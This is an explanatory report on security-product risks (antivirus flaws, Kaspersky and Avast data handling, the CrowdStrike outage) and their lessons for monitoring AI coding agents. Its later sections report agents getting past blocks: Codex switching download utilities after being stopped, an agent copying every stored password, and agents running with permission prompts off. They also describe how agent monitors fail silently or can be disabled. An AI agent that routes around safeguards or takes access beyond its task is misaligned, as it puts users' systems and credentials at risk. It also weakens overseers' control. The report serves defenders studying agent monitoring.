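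Apex One had a different weakness. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerability to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (2025) places it in the management console, which administrators use to control the software on a company's computers. Trend Micro fixed that flaw in August 2025, and CISA listed another Apex One flaw in May 2026. Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)* quotes the company as having seen "at least one attempt" to exploit the second flaw. A console attracts attackers because it controls so many machines. An agent monitor's console could be just as useful to them, since it controls which agents may run and what they may do.

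Microsoft wrote in 2018 that it knew of no real attacks on Defender. In April 2026, however, a disgruntled researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published working attacks on three Defender flaws, and the security company Huntress then saw an intruder use all three, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)*. On May 20, CISA (2026) added two Defender flaws to its catalog and gave federal agencies until June 3 to install the fixes or stop using the product, though Defender's default settings install such fixes automatically.

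More attacks on Defender became public before Microsoft had a fix. One appeared in June, hours after Microsoft's monthly security update (Constantin, 2026, *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*). Another followed in August (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms ShieldBreak Defender Flaw*). A third, in September, worked on computers with that month's patches (Arghire, 2026, *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*).

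These Defender flaws are less dangerous than the ones in Symantec's engine, because most of them only let an intruder who can already run programs on the computer take complete control of it. The privilege flaw that CISA listed in May came from how the engine follows links between files. Defender's sandbox would probably not have stopped it, because a privileged process still has to open and repair those files. Safer programming languages would not have helped much either, since few of the flaws in the table appear to be memory errors.

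Security products of this kind account for a small part of CISA's list. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between January 1 and November 27, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. The table's five entries from 2026 make up less than 2% of these. The share would be larger if firewalls were included. Fortinet, which is best known for its firewalls, had nine entries.

### Whether the protection is worth the risk

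Symantec's 2016 advisory disclosed the flaws in its scanner and recommended running both a firewall and anti-malware software. The recommendation was self-serving but probably right for most customers, because they faced a constant stream of new malware and there are no known attacks through the flaws Ormandy found. Symantec also rightly advised customers to give programs no more privilege than they need, but its own engine had more than it needed.

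Ormandy asked administrators to treat the larger attack surface as "a significant tradeoff" when deciding whether to install antivirus software, but he did not tell companies to remove it. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, its antivirus product prevents 200 infections a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses a flaw in the product to take over every machine. The flaw would cause an average of 100 infections a year, half as many as the product prevents. If the chance were 2%, the product would, on average, cause as many infections as it prevents.

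The average doesn't show whether losses are spread out or come all at once. Technicians can deal with 200 infections over a year, but losing 10,000 computers in one evening might close the company. NIST's suggestion of using different products on different key machines helps prevent such a loss. If the company ran one product on half of its computers and an equally good one on the rest, the expected loss would stay at 100 computers a year, but an attacker using a single flaw could take over only 5,000. The company would have to pay for and manage two products, and would be about twice as likely to have an attack of some kind.

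## Kaspersky, Avast and the data that security vendors hold

Customers give a security vendor access to their computers when they install its product, so the vendor doesn't need to find a flaw, as attackers did with Symantec's scanner. Many products also send the vendor files and records of what happens on the computer. The US government banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because of what Russia might do with that access. Avast, a British and Czech competitor, sold its users' browsing records to other companies.

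### What antivirus products send to their vendors

Vendors collect data mainly because they can't detect new threats well without it. Many products upload suspicious files for the vendor to study, and some, like Symantec's, also send lists of the programs on a computer. A product that warns about dangerous websites may have to check each address a user visits against a list on the vendor's servers.

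The same data has other uses. An uploaded file may contain private documents, and a list of a company's programs can reveal which ones are out of date and easy to attack. The web addresses that a product checks form a browsing history.

Kaspersky collects data from its customers' computers through the Kaspersky Security Network. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the US Commerce Department ruling that banned the company's software, the network can collect a computer's location, details of its hardware and software, the user's account names, downloaded files and some of the websites visited. The network selects suspicious files using indicators that Kaspersky can change every day, so a customer who agrees to share suspicious files can't know in advance which files those will be.

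### The files from an NSA contractor's computer

In October 2017, The Wall Street Journal reported that a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) had put highly classified files on a home computer. Russian hackers allegedly stole the files after Kaspersky's software detected them.

Kaspersky searched its own records and published its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. In 2014, the company was investigating the Equation Group, a team of hackers that some researchers had linked to the NSA. That September, its software found Equation malware on a computer in the Baltimore area. According to Kaspersky's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident*, the owner had turned on automatic uploads of new malware. One of the infected items was a compressed archive, and the software uploaded the whole archive.

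An analyst opened the archive and found what looked like the malware's source code and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company says it kept only the malware's executable files, and later required all its analysts to delete any material that might be classified.

The company also found another way hackers could have reached the files. In October 2014, the computer's owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing malware that gave outsiders access. This is a plausible explanation for a theft, but it doesn't rule out the newspaper's account.

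By Kaspersky's own account, its software copied apparently classified documents from an American's computer. Nobody has publicly proved that Russian intelligence got them from Kaspersky. The company found no sign that the archive had left its network, but it was investigating itself and had deleted the most important evidence. It also acknowledged that intruders had once broken into that network using spyware called Duqu 2.0, so somebody could in principle have taken files without its help. The newspaper dated the incident it reported to 2015, so it may not be the one Kaspersky described.

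Antivirus products normally upload archives that contain malware, so they can collect secrets without anyone intending it. An agent monitor that uploads suspicious session traces could easily do the same. If an agent reads a payroll file and then follows a malicious instruction, the trace that the vendor needs to study the attack may also contain employees' salaries.

### The federal ban and the failed court challenge

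In September 2017, a month before the newspaper story, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued *BOD 17-01*, a directive that gave most federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal, and 90 days to start removing them. The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The law, which DHS (2017) quoted in its notice, let the department act against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, so it did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

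In December 2017, Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government, starting in October 2018. Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the law. It argued that the law was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, meaning one that punishes a named person or company without a trial. In its complaint, Kaspersky (2018) pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

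A federal appeals court ruled against Kaspersky in November 2018. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Tatel (2018) wrote for the court that the ban was "prophylactic, not punitive." Congress could remove a risk from the government's own computers without waiting for harm. Kaspersky's suit against the directive also failed. The law was broader than the directive, so overturning the directive alone would not have helped the company.

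The court was deciding whether the case could go forward, a stage at which courts assume that the facts in the complaint are true, and it did not find that Kaspersky had spied for Russia. Tatel relied instead on three concerns that a DHS official had described to Congress: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law could compel the company to help, and antivirus software has broad access to any computer it runs on. The second concern applies to any company under Russian jurisdiction, even if its staff are honest, and the third applies to every antivirus vendor.

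### The 2024 ban on sales to Americans

The court had noted that everyone outside the federal government could still buy Kaspersky's products. The Commerce Department issued a broader ban in June 2024. Kaspersky could make no new sales to Americans from July 20, and it had until September 29 to stop sending them updates and collecting their data. The ban exempted purely informational services, such as training.

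The Bureau of Industry and Security based the decision on what Russia could make Kaspersky do. Russian law requires companies to help the FSB, Russia's security service, and Kaspersky did not dispute that the law applied to it. The bureau thought Russia could use the software to read files or install malware. It also thought Kaspersky could withhold new signatures from chosen customers, or tell Russian hackers which computers ran vulnerable programs. The published decision cites no case in which Kaspersky had done any of this to an American customer.

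Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data or data that did not identify anyone. It already processed threat data from North America on servers in Switzerland and had safeguards against malicious code in its updates. It also offered to change its American operations and staffing. The bureau answered that employees in Russia could still reach the systems, that managers could change internal policies at will, and that none of the proposals prevented Kaspersky from withholding signatures. The bureau's detailed reasons are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how good the rejected proposals were.

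The legal argument is strong for defense contractors, who can easily buy another product and have secrets that Russia wants. It is weaker for families with nothing of interest to a spy, though a hostile government might still find a use for millions of ordinary computers.

Leaving Russia might not have saved Kaspersky's American business. The Swiss company Acronis left Russia in early 2022 (*Бегство из России не помогло. Власти США запретили софт Acronis*, in the Russian trade publication CNews, 2026), but DHS banned it from federal systems in October 2026 (*DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems*, Federal News Network, 2026). *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that several administrations had examined the company's Russian ties.

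### How Avast sold browsing records

Avast's case involved no foreign government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, described the case in its *Complaint*. Avast settled without admitting or denying the charges.

Avast's antivirus software and browser extensions collected users' searches and the addresses of the pages they visited. The company advertised some of these products as protection against tracking. In 2013, it bought a competitor, Jumpshot, and soon turned it into a data business. From 2014 to January 2020, Jumpshot sold browsing records to more than 100 customers, including advertising companies and data brokers, and earned tens of millions of dollars.

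In one of its largest deals, Jumpshot agreed in 2017 to give the advertising group Omnicom every click by half of its users in six countries, including the US and Britain, for about $2 million a year. Jumpshot never deleted any of the data, and by 2020 it had more than eight million gigabytes.

Until October 2018, Avast's privacy policy didn't mention these sales. When the company asked users of some of its products for permission in 2019, fewer than half agreed, even though it told them the data would not identify them. Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after the FTC began investigating.

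### Why "anonymous" records could identify people

Avast ran the records through software that was supposed to remove identifying details, such as names, before Jumpshot received them. But most of Jumpshot's products gave each browser a permanent code and listed its visits under that code with exact times and the user's city. Anyone who linked a code to a person could then read that person's whole browsing history.

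Some web addresses are enough on their own to link browsing data to a person. In a sample of just 100 entries, the FTC found one from a French dating website that included a member's unique ID. Other entries were for a study of breast cancer symptoms, directions between two places on Google Maps, and government jobs in Fort Meade, Maryland, paying more than $100,000.

A combination of ordinary pages can also single someone out. Suppose Jumpshot has records on 100 million people, and one in 1,000 of them has visited a particular local newspaper's site. That leaves 100,000 people. If one in 1,000 of those has also visited a certain school's site, 100 remain, and a third, equally rare page would usually leave at most one. People who visit one of these pages may be more likely to visit the others, so it might take a few more pages, but most people visit far more than three.

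Buyers often had their own records to compare with Jumpshot's data. Omnicom's contract allowed it to match Jumpshot's codes to a data broker's, which could link a person's browsing history to the broker's records on that person. Some contracts prohibited buyers from identifying users, but the ban covered only attaching details such as a home address, and Jumpshot never checked whether buyers complied.

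Aggregated data would have been much safer. A table showing that 4,000 people in Chicago visited a clinic's website doesn't reveal who they were or what else they read. According to the FTC, Jumpshot's customers received individual records, although Avast's chief technology officer told users on a company forum in 2015 that they received only aggregated data.

### The order and the payment

The FTC's *Decision* bans Avast from selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. Avast had to delete Jumpshot's data and any models built from it, and tell Jumpshot's customers to do the same. The order also allows data to be called "deidentified" only if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular person or device, a stricter standard that Jumpshot's permanent codes would clearly fail.

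Avast also paid $16.5 million. Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, called this the largest payment in any case about a new privacy violation rather than a breach of an earlier order. The payment was less than Jumpshot's revenue. The FTC notified about 3.7 million people who had bought Avast's software and later sent 103,152 payments totaling nearly $15.3 million, or about $148 each. Fewer than 3% of the people it notified received anything. The notices went to buyers, although Avast had also collected data through its free products.

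### What a customer can check

A buyer worried only about foreign governments might have replaced Kaspersky with Avast, while concern only about the sale of personal data might have led to the opposite switch. Avast had a financial reason to misuse the data, so the FTC could change its behavior with penalties and a court-enforceable order. Kaspersky may have been unable to refuse the FSB even if it had every commercial reason to protect its customers.

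Contracts protect customers better against a vendor's own misconduct than against demands from the vendor's government. A customer can prohibit the vendor from selling its data and claim damages if it discovers that the vendor did so anyway. But a Russian company must obey Russian law regardless of its contract with an American hospital.

Processing data locally helps if it keeps the data away from the vendor. Servers in Switzerland offer limited protection if staff in Moscow can log in to them. Kaspersky also sold a Private Security Network designed to run inside a customer's own infrastructure, which DHS included in its 2017 directive. A vendor can't sell or hand over data it never receives, but it still supplies the updates and could withhold or tamper with them.

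An auditor can check who has had access to the data and whether the vendor deletes what it promised to delete. The FTC's order requires outside assessments of Avast every two years for 20 years, and the assessors may not rely mainly on what Avast's managers tell them. Even a careful audit can cover only what has already happened. Kaspersky offered to give an independent auditor all its data on the 2014 incident, but the auditor could not have examined the deleted archive.

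Kaspersky also offered to show its source code to American experts, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky provided further details on NSA Incident*. Experts can look for hidden functions in the version they receive, but they have to confirm that customers are running the same version, and repeat the work after each update. What the product uploads depends partly on its signatures, which change far more often than the program.

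A second team at Kaspersky reviewed each new signature, and competitors and outside researchers regularly analyzed the company's signatures, so somebody would probably have noticed one that searched for secret documents. These checks protect well against a signature sent to every customer, but less well against one sent to only a few.

Reviewing Avast's source code would probably not have exposed the sales. Reviewers would have seen the software sending web addresses to Avast, which is a reasonable way to check for dangerous websites. Jumpshot sold the records later, from its own servers.

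Companies that buy agent monitors should ask the same questions, because a session trace can contain source code, customer records and passwords. A gateway may also hold the keys to a company's AI accounts. The most dependable protection is to send the vendor less data. For example, a monitor could analyze the full trace on the customer's computers and send the vendor only the alert and the few steps that caused it, with any passwords removed. The vendor would then learn less from each attack and might be slower to recognize the next one.

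## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A customer that sends its security vendor less data still has to accept the vendor's updates. On July 19, 2024, an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, far more than McAfee's faulty update of April 2010 had disabled. The computers crashed because CrowdStrike's software tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. This small error did so much damage because the software ran in the Windows kernel, the update went to every customer at once, and many of those customers ran essential services.

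### What a content update is

CrowdStrike updates the sensor of its EDR product, Falcon, in two ways. One is a sensor release, which contains new program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tests each release, installs it on its own computers, and gives it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

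A content update contains only data, which specifies what behavior the existing code should look for. CrowdStrike can send one as soon as its engineers learn of a new attack technique. In July 2024, these updates had no staged rollout, and customers who had chosen to stay a version behind received them at the same time as everyone else.

Each sensor release includes templates, which are like blank forms with numbered fields. To detect a technique, an engineer fills in a form with a pattern for each field, and the sensor compares those patterns with activity on the computer. If a field doesn't matter, the engineer can enter a wildcard, which matches anything. These patterns are the behavioral rules that EDR vendors have to keep writing.

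### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The template defined 21 fields, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule built from the template had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

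| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | CrowdStrike releases the sensor version with the new template |
| March 5 | The template passes a stress test, and the first completed form goes to customers |
| April 8–24 | Three more forms go out and work as expected |
| July 19, 04:09 UTC | Two more go out, one with a real pattern in field 21 |
| July 19, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the update |
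| July 29 | About 99% of Windows sensors are online again |

When the next relevant event occurred on a computer with the new form, the sensor looked for a 21st value and read past the end of the list. It treated whatever it found there as the location of the value and tried to read from an invalid address. A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented this memory error, the same general kind as most of the flaws in Symantec's scanner.

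CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake. Nothing in its build process compared the number of fields with the number of values. Its 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in field 21, and the stress test used a form that matched any possible value. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new forms in July, but it was written to expect 21 values from the sensor. CrowdStrike relied on the earlier stress test and the four forms that had worked, and did not test the new ones on a working sensor before releasing them.

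Microsoft's certification program could not have caught the error either. CrowdStrike submits each sensor release for certification with the content files current at the time, but the faulty content came months later.

CrowdStrike correctly stressed that a content update is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver," but new data can make existing code do something it has never done before. The company had tested the data less thoroughly than the code, although either could crash the computer.

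### Why the whole computer stopped

When an ordinary program tries to read an invalid address, Windows can close that program and leave the others running. But the kernel manages memory, files and devices for every program. A fault in the kernel may have damaged Windows' own data, and continuing to run might corrupt the customer's files, so Windows stops the whole machine.

Security vendors accept this risk because code in the kernel can detect a program starting or a file changing and block it before it does harm. CrowdStrike's kernel driver also loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that runs before ordinary programs do.

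The repair was harder because CrowdStrike's software loads early in Windows startup. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. The others already had the faulty file on disk, and many crashed again before they could download a correction. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* described the repair as starting each computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and deleting the file.

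### How long an update should wait

If all 8.5 million computers received the file during those 78 minutes, the update disabled an average of about 109,000 a minute. The Witty worm took 45 minutes to reach most of its 12,000 victims. A vendor's update system is faster than a worm because it is already connected to every customer's computer and has permission to change the software on it.

Vendors built these systems to keep up with fast attackers, but the same speed leaves little time to notice a mistake.

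One compromise is to send each update to a small test group first and make everyone else wait. Suppose that:

- q is the probability that the update is faulty
- C is the cost of a crash on one computer
- r is the probability that, during the wait, the computer meets an attack that only the update would have stopped
- L is the loss from that attack

If the test group reveals every fault, waiting saves an average of q × C per computer and costs r × L. It is worthwhile when

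q × C > r × L

If one update in 10,000 is faulty and a crash costs $500, waiting saves five cents per computer. If an attack costs $50,000, waiting a few hours makes sense as long as r is below one in a million. r is probably that low for most new techniques, but it could be thousands of times higher for a worm like Witty, so a vendor also needs a way to send urgent updates faster.

CrowdStrike released the July update to gather telemetry on "possible novel threat techniques," so a delay of several hours would have done customers almost no harm. If the company had first released it to one computer in 1,000, the fault would have crashed about 8,500 machines instead of 8.5 million.

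CrowdStrike now sends content updates to progressively larger groups and watches for problems at each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security vendors in Microsoft's partner program to release updates gradually.

Staged updates work best for faults that are common and obvious. A computer that crashes stops reporting to the vendor, which should notice within minutes. If an update makes the sensor miss an attack, or blocks a program that only a few customers use, the test group may show nothing unusual. The test group also has to resemble the rest of the customers, and McAfee's test computers in 2010 did not.

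### Many companies with the same vendor

By Microsoft's count, the faulty update reached less than 1% of all Windows machines. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft emphasized that "this was not a Microsoft incident" and said the disruption was wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

Companies that share a security vendor are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose three airlines fly the same route, and each loses its computers one day in every 1,000. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together about one day in a billion, and a stranded passenger can nearly always rebook. If the failures are all caused by updates from the same security vendor, all three will be down together one day in 1,000.

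Each airline has the same number of bad days in both cases, so it has little reason to choose a different vendor from its competitors. It may even prefer the popular one, which sees more attacks and is easier to justify to the board. Passengers have no say in that choice but bear much of the resulting harm.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. It puts its out-of-pocket losses at some $500 million, according to Law360's *Ga. Judge Trims Delta's IT Outage Suit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta has an incentive to claim a large amount in its lawsuit, but the figure gives some idea of what the outage cost one badly affected customer. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused offers of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

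Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, accusing it of gross negligence and of installing the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the suit to proceed, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, relied partly on Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports this argument, since the fault did not depend on any unusual setup. The court has not yet decided whether skipping that test was gross negligence, which requires more than ordinary carelessness. Delta's contract and Georgia law limit the damages it can recover.

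In its quarterly report of June 2026, CrowdStrike said that it and Delta were still exchanging evidence. Courts had dismissed several shareholder suits against the company's executives and directors in March and April, and in May a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by airline passengers. CrowdStrike recorded about $18 million in net expenses related to the outage for the three months to the end of April. That is less than 4% of the loss Delta claims, though a verdict for Delta could add to CrowdStrike's expenses.

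### Who may run code in the Windows kernel

If security products ran outside the kernel, a similar error would probably crash only the product. Microsoft controls Windows and could require vendors to make this change, but it also sells security software, and its competitors have long suspected it of using one business to help the other.

Antivirus vendors objected to limits on kernel access in 2006, when Microsoft was preparing to release Windows Vista. The 64-bit version included PatchGuard, which shut the computer down if a program altered the kernel's own code. Malware altered the kernel to hide itself, but some antivirus products did so to block suspicious behavior. Symantec and McAfee complained that Microsoft, which had just started selling its own antivirus software, was shutting them out. The European Commission was already in a long antitrust dispute with Microsoft and was watching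 Vista closely. That October, Microsoft agreed to give vendors official interfaces for blocking suspicious behavior without altering the kernel. Vendors could still load their own drivers into the kernel, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

In December 2009, alongside a settlement with the Commission over web browsers, Microsoft made a broader promise to let other companies' security products use the same Windows interfaces as its own. After the 2024 outage, a Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that this promise prevented the company from closing off Windows as Apple had done with its own system. That explanation was incomplete, because Microsoft had promised equal access and could have moved every vendor out of the kernel if it had moved its own products too.

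### The new Windows platform

Microsoft discussed changes with security vendors at a summit in September 2024 and gave some of them a private preview of its new Windows endpoint security platform in July 2025. It released the platform for general use on November 17, 2026.

In the platform that Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes, Windows itself detects events such as a program starting or a file changing and passes them to the security product. The product runs like an ordinary program and can have Windows block an action. Windows has a way to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

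With this design, CrowdStrike's error in 2024 would most likely have crashed Falcon and left Windows running. The computers would have lost some protection until Falcon restarted, but employees could have kept working and CrowdStrike could have sent a fix over the network.

Few products used the platform at first. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to ship products using it by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike and ESET early in 2027. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI gave dates in the first half of 2027. Microsoft planned only a preview for its own Defender in the first quarter. The title of Cimpanu (2026), *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, therefore fairly described the situation on November 23.

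A vendor can adopt the platform and still run code in the kernel. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu called the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have. In 2024, the company wrote that significant work remained before a strong product could do without a kernel driver. As long as Falcon keeps its driver, a fault in it can still crash the computer, although staged updates make another outage on the scale of 2024 less likely.

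Vendors worry that their products will detect less outside the kernel. ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warned that reducing kernel access could make it harder for vendors to protect computers. ThreatDown sells such protection, but the concern is reasonable because a security product can respond only to events that Windows reports. The platform's first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources that programs use. *Windows Endpoint Security Platform*, from Elastic Security Labs, part of another competing vendor, examined the platform with a kernel debugger to find out what it could and couldn't yet do.

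Microsoft's position as a competitor is harder to fix with engineering. Microsoft decides which events Windows reports, and it promotes Defender against the security companies that depend on those reports. In October 2026, *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader in the 2026 Worldwide Modern Endpoint* (Lefferts, 2026) advertised IDC's high ranking of Microsoft's endpoint security. John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft products, said in CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* that he could see less need for other vendors' EDR and antivirus tools if Microsoft's were powerful enough.

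Microsoft's answer, quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, is that participation "has to be equal and transparent." The best evidence of this would be Defender working entirely through the new platform, with no private access to the kernel. If Defender then needed an event that the platform did not report, Microsoft would have to add it for everyone. A preview of Defender on the platform is a start, but it doesn't show that Defender will give up its other access.

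### What agent developers let monitors see

Agent monitors similarly depend on agent developers for hooks. A monitor may also need the agent's logs and a record of the model's reasoning to judge why the agent took an action. The developer decides whether to provide each of these and can change them in any update.

Coding agents are fairly open to monitors. In 2025, Claude Code and Cursor both introduced the hooks that Falcon Guardian uses. Claude Code can also send records of its tool calls to a customer's own logging system. A vendor whose monitor relies on these features still has to keep up with each product separately, because agent developers don't all offer the same hooks.

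Developers have been more protective of their models' reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the full text, partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic also began returning summaries with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. A summary can leave out the sentence a monitor most needs, such as one where the model considers getting around a restriction. The developer's own monitor can read the full text, which gives it an advantage much like the one security vendors feared Microsoft would keep for Defender.

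Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold an agent's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it may contain private data or harmful information that the final answer leaves out. Developers could compromise by letting an approved monitor analyze the full reasoning on their servers and return only a verdict. The monitoring vendor would depend on the developer even more, but customers would get an assessment from someone other than the agent's developer.

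SentinelOne's chief product officer, Chris Corde, sees a more basic problem with ordinary EDR. He told Alspach (2026), in *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*, that because agents' activities take place inside agent platforms, "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs." SentinelOne had introduced a product to monitor these activities a week before the interview. It combines the company's EDR sensor with technology from Prompt Security and, like Falcon Guardian, connects each prompt to the actions that follow.

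An ordinary EDR sensor can record an agent starting a program or changing a file directly on an employee's laptop, so the claim that such sensors can't detect agents at all is too broad. The sensor usually lacks the context to explain the action, which is a serious but narrower gap.

Corde's example of Claude running in a virtual machine is stronger. A virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one. A sensor on the real computer may detect only the program that runs the simulation and any files the two share, not the individual commands run inside it. Corde also said that the virtual machine effectively had the model embedded in it, but Claude's models run on servers, so the agent must still send its requests over the network, where a gateway could record them.

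Corde concludes that only EDR vendors, or others with software permanently on the computer, can monitor agents properly, because gateways miss much of what agents do to local files. CrowdStrike makes much the same argument for its own sensor. Both companies would benefit if customers believed this, but neither can see an agent's full reasoning without the developer's help, wherever its sensor runs.

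CrowdStrike paid about $212 million in September 2025 for Pangea, a company that monitors AI systems. If customers buy agent monitors mainly from their EDR vendors, the concentration that made the 2024 outage so disruptive will extend to agents, and a single faulty update could affect both the computers and the agents working on them.

A faulty agent monitor could cause an outage even without kernel access. If a company sends all its agents' requests through one gateway, a bad rule there could stop every agent at once. The company could let requests pass whenever the gateway fails, but then an attacker might disable the gateway to avoid monitoring. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading files and drafting text during a failure, but hold payments, deletions and messages to outsiders until the monitor works again.

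Hooks can fail in ways that are harder to notice than a crash. If an agent's developer renames the tool that runs commands, and the monitor has a rule for the old name only, the agent keeps working and the monitor raises no alerts, so the customer may believe that nothing is wrong. To catch a silent failure, the customer could have an agent attempt a harmless action that the monitor should block, and repeat the test after every update to the agent or the monitor.

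## Coding agents that set off security alerts in 2026

In 2026, many companies found that coding agents were setting off alerts in their existing security products. Like intruders, these agents read stored passwords, download programs, and run commands that most employees never use. Two security vendors, Sophos and Intezer, published figures on these alerts that summer.

### A week of blocked actions

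Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026. The company counted the machines on which behavioral rules in its Windows product had blocked something an AI agent started. Rules against credential access (attempts to get at stored passwords and keys) accounted for 56.2% of these hits. Rules against execution (suspicious ways of running code) accounted for 28.8%.

A single rule, which stops programs from decrypting login data saved in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the credential hits, or roughly a quarter of all blocks. GStack, a popular set of skills for coding agents, decrypts this data so an agent can use websites on a person's behalf. Password-stealing malware decrypts the same data. Sophos thought the GStack activity it examined was almost certainly harmless, but that blocking it was still correct.

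In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. Sophos blocked it because the agent had used a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes and then switched to a second utility, which Sophos also blocked. Simple malware usually stops when its one method fails, so analysts had treated a change of tools as a sign of a human intruder. Coding agents now routinely switch tools when a command fails.

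Some cases were harder to judge. Cursor tried to add a script that would run every time the computer started, and Sophos could not determine what the script was for.

The percentages are shares of total blocks, so they don't measure how often a coding agent triggers one. They also depend on which rules Sophos allows to block. Among rules that only record activity, the largest groups concerned evading detection (38.5%) and communicating with an outside controller (34.0%). Sophos called its data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and said the change in what its rules detect was not yet large.

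### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

Intezer sells software that investigates alerts from other vendors' products. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers and found that about 73,000 of them (0.43%) were related to AI. Fishbein sorted these by what had actually happened:

| Category | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
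| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | A genuine Claude installer that set off a ransomware alarm |
| Risk | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent that copied every password stored on a Mac to a file in order to read one |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email that used an AI company's name |

Many of the alerts in the risk category came from agents running with their permission prompts turned off. No attacker was involved, but nobody would have had a chance to refuse a harmful command.

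The 15 or so real attacks are weak evidence of how often attackers take over agents. Fishbein found no confirmed attack carried out by a customer's own agent, and most of the examples are phishing emails. One example may not have been an attack. Cursor had used a known password-stealing technique to copy the memory of a running program, but Fishbein thought it was probably trying to debug something. That would make the alert a risk rather than an attack under Fishbein's definitions. The category has so few alerts that reclassifying two or three would noticeably change the total.

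The growth figures are also hard to compare. Fishbein reports a 685% increase between February and June, nearly eightfold in four months, and elsewhere an 18-fold increase in six months. Both can be true if they cover different periods, since growth at the first rate would reach about 22-fold in six months. But Intezer had stable reporting across regions only from February to June, so the 18-fold figure must include less reliable months. Fishbein also applies the 685% to both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts, which would be correct only if total alerts had stayed the same.

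Intezer benefits if companies believe they have too many false alerts to handle themselves, but its main finding is probably right, because Sophos reported the same problem with its own rules even though this reflects poorly on its product. Both studies mostly concern endpoint rules that vendors wrote before coding agents were common, so they don't show how well a dedicated agent monitor, or a rule written for agent sessions, would perform.

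### Why most alarms are false

Better rules would help, but when real threats are rare, most alarms can still be false, as they were for the antivirus scanner that checked a million files. Axelsson worked through this problem in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare real intrusions are.

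Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log entries a day and had two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten entries. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

The same calculation works for agents. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

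- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are correct: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

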